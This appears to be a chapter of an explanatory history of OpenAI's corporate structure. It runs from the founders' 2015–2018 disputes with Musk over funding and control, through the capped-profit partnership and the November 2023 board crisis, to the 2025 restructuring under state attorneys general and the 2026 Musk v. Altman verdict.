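Musk answered within two hours. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary muddied people's incentives. He wrote that it would probably be better "to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

Musk didn't elaborate, but his version had clear advantages. Staff would own part of the lab and gain if it succeeded. Investors could supply much more money than donors usually do, and the charity could take on unprofitable work. Altman had wanted to keep researchers' wealth separate from the lab's success as a safeguard, but Musk considered that a defect. Both had a point, because owning a stake in the lab encourages people to work hard but also to rush.

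A "parallel" company would have the researchers and the technology, but nothing would oblige it to follow the charity's mission. Sutskever made this objection when the idea came up again in 2017. He preferred a new company that was itself bound to the mission, because an ordinary company next to the nonprofit would not be "beholden" to anything.

In 2015 Musk didn't press the point. Two days after his email he was commenting on the launch announcement and promising money.

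### Why they chose a charity

OpenAI publicly explained its choice to be a nonprofit as a way to stay free from investors. In *Introducing OpenAI*, the founding announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) argued that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on doing good, and that a nonprofit could create value for everyone instead of for shareholders.

In private the founders had more practical reasons too. Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same job at OpenAI, wanted it to enter the field as a neutral group that could work with anyone. A new company would have looked like one more competitor. He thought being neutral was the best way to become a leading research institution quickly.

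The other practical reason was recruiting. Musk told Altman the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In his draft, Musk admitted the pay was low compared with other offers and said he hoped the best researchers would care more about the goal and the structure. DeepMind was already preparing large counteroffers.

OpenAI's openness also helped with recruiting, and the founders never meant it to be permanent. In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Demis Hassabis wrote it, according to a collection of trial exhibits on Hugging Face. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with hiring. Musk answered, "Yup." Three weeks earlier, the announcement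 had told the public that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish.

In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million. Under the draft terms, OpenAI would also test Microsoft's software and "evangelize" its cloud to other developers. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped the demand and agreed that either side could end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI kept its independence, but its researchers did not get the guaranteed supply of computing they had wanted.

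### The missing money

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told them to announce $1 billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote. OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly 13% of the sum announced. *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that at the trial Musk put his own share at $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and argued that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas. In 2017 he had complained to Brockman that he was providing 70% of the cash and that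 several people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

Meanwhile, the founders came to believe that they needed far more than $1 billion. Sutskever explained why in two emails to Musk in the summer of 2017. In the past, a big cluster of computers had let a lab run more experiments at once but had not sped up any single large experiment, so academic groups could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to run one experiment on hundreds of processors, and Sutskever thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

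OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. He believed that AGI would ultimately require less than $10 billion of hardware.

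A charity with rich donors could afford the 5,000 GPUs, but the $10 billion was more than seventy times what the nonprofit ever raised. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his notes that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not make the lab go any faster just then. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively.

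The founders decided to change the charity because they were worried about what AGI would cost later, not because it was about to collapse. The spending of frontier labs since then has proved them right.

### A company under Musk's control

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right form early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Later that month, after Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans, Brockman sketched three stages for OpenAI. It would remain a research nonprofit until the end of the year, then in 2018 become a for-profit developing AI and hardware. At some later date, which he marked with two question marks, it would become a government project.

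On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that the win was the "triggering event" for the next step.

For several weeks the founders were close to a deal. They settled on a public benefit corporation, which they called a B-corp, and intended to keep the nonprofit in some form. According to call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk described the new entity as essentially philanthropic and insisted that they must not "lose moral high ground". On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

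The founders could not agree on who would control the proposed company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own between 50% and 60% of the shares. According to DW, Altman later testified that an early figure had been 90%. Musk also proposed appointing four directors himself and having the ordinary shareholders elect three, who would in practice be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

Musk had a reasonable case for control. He was the largest donor by far and was offering much more, and his name would attract other investors. He told the others he needed control because he had suffered from lacking it in the past. He also expected his control to be brief. The board would grow to 12 members and probably 16, so his four votes would shrink from a majority to a quarter. If everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose". At the trial he compared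 this to Tesla, where he had once held a majority and now owned around 15%, according to PBS.

But under a rule in the same email, Musk's control would have declined only if he allowed it. Adding or removing a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked either change.

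In August, Brockman and Sutskever had told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, that their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They insisted that power over the company be spread out after two or three years, whatever happened to the founders. Musk found this "very annoying" and suggested that they start a company. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. When the founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk reportedly suggested that it might pass to his children.

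On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman set out their objections in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. They argued that OpenAI existed partly to prevent Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

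They also rejected Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They argued that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it. DeepMind's founders, who were negotiating with Google at the time, had faced a similar problem.

Money also mattered to the two men, who admitted in the email that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. In private notes that month, quoted in a court order on FindLaw, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He listed "the economics" among the things that accepting Musk's terms would ruin. Musk told the jury that his co-founders had gone back on what they had agreed and really wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. They were probably motivated by both money and concern about control. The argument about control holds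 either way, because Musk's own proposal contained the voting rule.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman were nearly as wary of Altman. They told him they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive or whether AGI was really his main motivation.

Musk replied nine minutes later that they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would not fund it until they had firmly committed to stay. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's lawyer said at the trial that Musk had stopped donations of $5 million a quarter in the middle of the talks. Reid Hoffman, who had also offered to back DeepMind's separation from Google, covered OpenAI's salaries and running costs.

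As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no owners, but it had depended for two years on a single donor, who could threaten it about as effectively as an owner could. Sutskever had worried about something like this before the launch, texting Brockman in November 2015 that "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it".

### Looking for $10 billion

After the talks failed, everyone went back to the nonprofit for the time being. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations with a determined effort. Altman was sure only of tens of millions. One potential funder had disliked the for-profit plan and seemed willing to give more if OpenAI remained a charity. Altman guessed the amount might be $100 million, which would fund substantial research but was only 1% of what they thought they would need.

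Musk offered to consider funding them again if he got two more board seats and if Brockman and Sutskever promised to stay for a time and not to poach staff. They never agreed. In November Brockman ranked the options in his journal, putting a B-corp with a suitable control structure first, then a nonprofit with lots of funding, then quitting to work on something of their own. He also wrote that he and Sutskever preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

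Brockman was uneasy about how to get to his first choice. He wrote that converting the nonprofit to a B-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", a remark Musk's lawyers emphasised at the trial. OpenAI says he was referring to a narrower case, in which the founders accepted Musk's terms, promised to stay a nonprofit and then converted anyway. The surrounding notes partly support this. Brockman wrote that he couldn't claim to be committed to the nonprofit if they might change it three months later. But he also expected Musk to complain, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him.

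In January 2018 the founders briefly considered an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. They aimed to raise $10 billion, and the offering could have brought in money on that scale without giving any single investor control. One version would have sold computing in advance. Members of the safety team worried about unintended effects. Musk had at first agreed to the idea, according to OpenAI, but concluded that it would cause a "massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI. By then the other founders no longer favoured the idea either.

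### Tesla as the cash cow

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded his email to Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom he had hired away to work on Tesla's self-driving software. Karpathy replied with a strong argument for putting OpenAI inside a larger company.

Karpathy began with costs. DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and might soon spend twice that. Alphabet had earned about $20 billion that year and could cover the expense even if DeepMind never made any money. He argued that OpenAI was spending money quickly and had no way to reach that scale. It might also be helping Google, which could copy anything OpenAI published and apply it with far more computing power.

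He then considered turning OpenAI into a company, which would probably attract a lot of investment. But building a product from scratch would take years and distract from research, and the investors might push the lab in the wrong directions.

Karpathy thought OpenAI's remaining option was to attach itself to an existing business, and that Tesla was the only suitable one. Tesla had the cars, the computers inside them and the supply chain. He thought OpenAI's researchers could help it produce a full self-driving system in two or three years, after which Tesla would sell many more vehicles and the revenue would pay for AGI research. He called Tesla OpenAI's "cash cow" and could see nothing else that might reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

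Musk passed this on and called it "exactly right", though he thought that even with Tesla the chance of counterbalancing Google was small. According to OpenAI's timeline *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), Musk was offering an immediate budget of $1 billion, which would then increase exponentially. The initial $1 billion was more than seven times what the charity raised in total.

The founders refused mainly because the team didn't want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had also pointed out in September that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns did not match OpenAI's mission, and Sutskever didn't want to be locked into a strategy that only Tesla could carry out. A division of Tesla would have reported to Musk, so agreeing in February would have given him the control the founders had rejected in September, this time without a board that could outvote him.

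Some of OpenAI's staff already had experience of what working for a parent company could be like. According to OpenAI, Musk asked it early in 2017 to send a team to help fix Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and another colleague spent significant time on this, and Karpathy ended up joining Tesla. Karpathy's plan would have put self-driving first, because it had to pay for everything else.

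Karpathy was right that OpenAI needed a source of money on Google's scale, but he was wrong that only Tesla could provide it, since Microsoft invested $1 billion eighteen months later. His self-driving forecast was also too optimistic. In early 2021 Tesla's cars still needed a driver watching the road, so OpenAI would have had to wait a long time for profits from self-driving.

Musk left the board in February 2018. He told the staff to pursue the billions they thought they could raise, and said he would work on AGI at Tesla. That December he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

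### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, before it had found any investors. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It states that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped someone else build AGI that benefits everyone.

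The charter's most unusual clause committed OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The reasoning is that two labs in a close race will each skip precautions for fear of losing. If the lab that is behind stops competing and lends its people and computers to the leader, the leader can slow down without that fear.

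The Charter names no outside judge of whether the conditions hold. OpenAI itself would have to conclude that it was behind, that the leader was within two years of success, and that the leader could be trusted. The promise would most likely have failed on trust, because the obvious candidate for leader in 2018 was DeepMind, and two of OpenAI's founders had written seven months before the Charter that they feared DeepMind's chief executive might set up a dictatorship.

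The clause still gave OpenAI a public reason to stop that its staff and later its investors had accepted in advance. A charity can keep a promise like this fairly easily because, unlike a company, it doesn't need the consent of shareholders who would lose their money.

OpenAI kept citing the clause for years, including in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described it as part of a structure designed to produce good outcomes. But Altman (2026) made no such promise in *Our principles*. He expected only that there would be periods when OpenAI had to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The new version requires much less of OpenAI, which could cooperate on a safety problem for six months and then resume competing.

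### The capped-profit company

By the time Musk left, Brockman had noticed that the rich people he was asking for money had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Altman looked for a way to take their investments without giving up the charity. In March 2018 he was considering a deal in which four or five large companies would invest and could earn back at most 50 times their money. The companies seemed willing to do it just for access to the technology.

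OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, on 11 March 2019. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business while limited partners supply money and share the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Most of OpenAI's staff, around 100 people, moved to the new company.

*OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) described several protections for the mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions on payouts. Altman later told Musk that the board could also cancel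 all the equity if safety required it.

This dealt with the founders' objections to each of the earlier proposals. Investors could put in billions without getting the votes Musk had wanted. The charity controlled the company, unlike the company in Musk's 2015 plan, and it was not part of a car company. Altman became chief executive and was one of three employees on the board of eight.

OpenAI capped each investor's profits separately. First-round investors, including Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture firm Khosla Ventures, could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples.

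TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach its limit only after returning $1 billion. Any return above that limit would depend on how much OpenAI LP eventually earned. Suppose the $10 million bought a claim on 1% (an invented figure) of everything the company would ever pay out.

| Total paid out by OpenAI LP | 1% of the total | The investor keeps | The nonprofit receives from this stake |
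| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The cap costs this investor nothing until OpenAI LP has paid out $100 billion. At $1 trillion in payouts, the nonprofit takes 90% of the stake's earnings. OpenAI's founders thought results on that scale mattered most, and the company told Fortune (2019) that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. If they were right, most of the value would go to the nonprofit. If OpenAI only became a very successful software company, its investors could keep everything their stakes earned, much as in any other startup.

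OpenAI also argued that the cap would make it safer. With returns limited, the company would have no incentive to pursue endless profit and risk releasing something catastrophic. But the cap removes that incentive only once returns reach the limit. Until then, investors still gain from every extra dollar of profit, and a limit of 100 times their investment is very high. DeepMind's early investors did exceptionally well when Google bought it, and they made about 50 times their money.

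The other doubt was whether the terms would last. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap on returns from 100 times the investment to 1,000, given that it had already changed from being a nonprofit. The question was fair, because the nonprofit's board was supposed to guard the cap but would also want to raise more money, and investors could make a looser cap a condition of investing. The announcement also allowed for changes to the structure as the world changed. OpenAI kept the capped-profit form for six years.

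Musk saw the announcement before it came out and asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI offered him shares more than once, and he declined. In October 2022, when he heard that investors valued the company at $20 billion, he texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch".

Microsoft made the first very large investment, $1 billion, in July 2019. It was not part of the first round, and OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns. A cap of 100 times the investment would have let Microsoft earn up to $100 billion, compared with $1 billion on a $10 million stake.

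Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, three years after OpenAI had refused even to promote Microsoft's cloud. Brockman saw no conflict with the mission, because OpenAI could license its technology but didn't have to, and would refuse any licence that went against the mission. He was right about the formal terms, but Altman had been working since at least December 2018 to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, which would make one company its largest investor, its supplier and its main route to customers.

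## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: the board's defeat and the restructuring

By the autumn of 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and ChatGPT had turned a research lab into one of the world's most valuable startups. The nonprofit's board still legally controlled the capped-profit company and could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman. By late on Tuesday 21 November it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

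### Five days in November

The board had only six members because three others had left earlier in the year. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the lab. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company that day.

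The only reason OpenAI gave in its announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he seriously misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected to feel strongly about it either way.

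Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to a dispute about safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the episode tested whether a nonprofit board could remove a chief executive it no longer trusted, and was not clearly an attempt to stop a dangerous product.

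The spring 2026 trial revisited the dismissal without settling who had been right. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes hours of testimony about the dismissal, which Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used to question Altman's integrity and commitment to the mission.

### Why legal control was not enough

The staff had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. If the lab fell apart, the sale would not happen and the shares might be worth very little. Many employees also admired Altman and were angry that nobody would explain the decision. Money and loyalty both gave them reason to support him, so it's hard to say how much each mattered.

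Over the weekend, the board refused to reinstate Altman and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. After the announcement, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

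A threat like this gets stronger as more people sign. An employee who stays behind alone owns part of an empty company, so once most colleagues look likely to leave, it makes sense to leave with them.

The threat to leave for Microsoft was believable because Microsoft already had the computers and the right to use the researchers' earlier work. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft held a licence to everything OpenAI developed short of AGI. DeepMind's researchers at Google had no such company to move to. Microsoft did not need to threaten to cut OpenAI off. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

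According to the staff's letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This correctly described the directors' duty, because closing a charity can sometimes be the best way to serve its purpose, but it sounded absurd to people who were about to lose their jobs and savings.

Destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because the same people would have carried on at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any authority over them. A director who thought OpenAI was becoming reckless would therefore have had a good reason to give in, since even a weakened nonprofit board offered more influence over the lab than no board.

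The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, or found a lasting replacement, and by staying silent they left it to Altman's supporters to explain events. If they had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept some employees on their side. But they would still have faced the share sale and Microsoft's offer, and I doubt better communication alone would have been enough.

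The board won some concessions in the settlement. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation. He regained the seat in March 2024, after the law firm reported its findings.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

The nonprofit's legal powers survived the crisis, but OpenAI soon proposed to give them up. Investors disliked the caps on their returns and had just seen how much trouble the board could cause. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could cut its investment to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of that year.

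On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced its plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, which would run the business. The nonprofit would give up its control in exchange for shares and spend the proceeds on charity in areas such as health care, education and science. The campaign group Not For Private Gain later pointed out that this would have left an ordinary PBC alongside a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. The plan resembled Musk's 2015 suggestion.

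OpenAI argued that it now needed far more capital than its founders had expected, and that investors who could provide that much wanted ordinary shares. It also argued that the restructuring would make the charity very rich, whereas the charity's existing claim on profits above the caps might never be worth anything.

The critics' main objection was that control of a leading AGI lab was worth more to the mission than a large endowment, because a charity with billions of dollars can pay for safety research but can't stop a release. *Not For Private Gain*, the open letter that gave the campaign its name, went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. Its signatories, who included former OpenAI employees, AI researchers and legal scholars, asked them to make OpenAI answer basic questions about the plan and to keep the nonprofit in control (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's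 Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*).

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024 after hearing that OpenAI planned to convert. She represented OpenAI's beneficiaries, who were "all of humanity". She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

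Musk also opposed the plan, but he now owned a competitor, xAI. He was already suing OpenAI, and in February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board refused, but the offer still made the conversion harder, because a charity can't sell an asset cheaply to insiders when somebody else has publicly offered more.

On 5 May 2025, after discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would keep control. The company would still become a PBC and remove the caps on profits.

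Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise the letter, told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on his concerns. OpenAI's existing company had to put the mission ahead of profit, and he expected that a PBC would only have to balance the two. He and a smaller group wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, complaining that the new plan dropped the limits on investors' profits and left unclear whether the company's leaders would have a legal duty to the mission.

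OpenAI rejected this kind of criticism in a letter to Bonta's office on 15 May. Responding to a critics' petition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments failed once the facts were fairly stated. But over the next five months the terms kept getting closer to what the critics wanted, which suggests that the attorneys general shared some of the critics' worries.

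### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities* describes how ownership was divided.

| Holder | Share of the company | Directors it can appoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26%, plus a right to more | all |
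| Microsoft | about 27% | none |
| Current and former employees, other investors | about 47% | none |

Although the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, it appoints the whole board because it holds the Class N common stock, a separate kind of share whose holder alone can appoint directors. This works like the special share in the invented lab Tern, except that Tern's trust had no claim on profits and the Foundation has a very large one.

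This also protects the Foundation's control when OpenAI raises money. If the company issued new shares that made up a tenth of the enlarged total, the Foundation's stake would shrink from 26% to 23.4%, but it would still appoint every director.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement between Bonta's office and OpenAI, sets out how the Foundation can defend this position. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or amend its charter in ways that specifically harm the Class N holder. It also needs approval to create new shares that carry a vote on directors, except for some Class B shares, including those issued in acquisitions.

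The Foundation can also remove directors. The agreement describes its power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so others might also be able to remove a director. If they did, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

The main weakness is that the Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. Bonta's office must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the office time to review the decision and perhaps go to court, but does not let it veto the decision.

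The nonprofit gave up the excess profits it would have received under the old caps. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose every investor's stake had the same terms as the invented one in the earlier example, which reached its cap once the company had paid out $100 billion. If OpenAI paid out $100 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and would receive $26 billion as a 26% shareholder. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $900 billion under the caps and would receive $260 billion as a shareholder. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout were about $135 billion.

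The real caps varied between investors, and this calculation ignores dilution and the Foundation's right to extra shares. Still, the new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI is merely successful, and much worse if AGI is as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected.

Microsoft also renegotiated, giving up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). That is about five years of compute spending at the 2026 rate Epoch AI gives for OpenAI. Because OpenAI can now use other suppliers, Microsoft would find it harder to repeat what it did in November 2023, but it remains one of the companies whose opposition would hurt OpenAI most.

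The new terms also weakened a power the board held over Microsoft. Under the earlier deal, the board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and therefore what Microsoft's licence covered. An independent panel must now verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decides. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first.

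### What the attorneys general required

The most important condition is that, on questions of safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission and forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests. The usual PBC balancing applies to everything else, such as prices, acquisitions and advertising. This partly answers Hedley's objection, but much depends on what counts as a safety question, and OpenAI had not published a definition by September 2026.

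The agreements also gave powers to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board that oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

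The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was chair when the restructuring took effect. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive the same information as its directors.

At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director. They also required a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides who meets that test. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

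Several other terms address how little outsiders know about what a lab is doing. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which goes well beyond Delaware's rules for an ordinary PBC. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research and technology it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides.

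California's agreement can end only if both sides consent, and a San Francisco court decides disputes about it. DeepMind's founders had no such outside party to enforce their 2014 agreement with Google.

Frazier thinks relying on state attorneys general is a mistake, because they lack the resources to supervise companies like OpenAI and different states may reach different answers. He would prefer a federal charter for frontier labs. The OpenAI negotiations are some evidence against his view, since two states coordinated for a year and obtained changes OpenAI had not offered. But negotiating one deal with a company that needs the states' approval is easier than supervising it for years afterwards.

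### Musk v. Altman

The restructuring went ahead while Musk's lawsuit, filed in federal court in California in August 2024, was still pending. By the time of the trial, his two main claims were that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning his $38 million in donations into a business worth hundreds of billions, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023.

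Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). His lawyer, Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and started selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had wanted control for himself, left when he couldn't get it, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor.

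On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so he had to show a breach that he could not have known about before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had ended in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until 2023, when by his account Microsoft's investment removed the caps on profits.

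The verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was free to disagree with it. She accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She had earlier refused to dismiss the case on the same grounds, because the two sides disagreed about the facts and she wanted a jury to hear them.

The court never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders had breached it, or whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the result "substantive" and said it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use as a weapon. OpenAI did win, but the verdict addressed only whether Musk had sued in time, so it is not evidence that the restructuring was lawful or served the mission.

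Molo said he planned to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had "a substantial amount of evidence" to support its finding. Appeal courts are much more willing to correct a judge's reading of the law than a jury's finding about what someone knew and when.

### Two directors out of eleven

Much of the argument about the Foundation's first year concerns who sits on its board. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later for the US government. He became the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline.

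The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. California's text refers to a "current" director serving only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that an existing director had to give up a seat on the company's board. Delaware requires only two separate directors, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve on the company's board. Even if a simple majority is enough to remove the company's directors, the two who serve only on the Foundation's board would need the votes of at least four of those nine. In 2023 the three outside directors needed only one more vote, Sutskever's, to remove Altman.

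OpenAI's defenders could reply that overlap lets the Foundation's directors learn what the company is doing by attending its meetings, instead of relying on what managers choose to pass on. Separate boards can also turn into rivals. But this argument would be better if the overlapping directors had fewer interests in OpenAI's commercial success.

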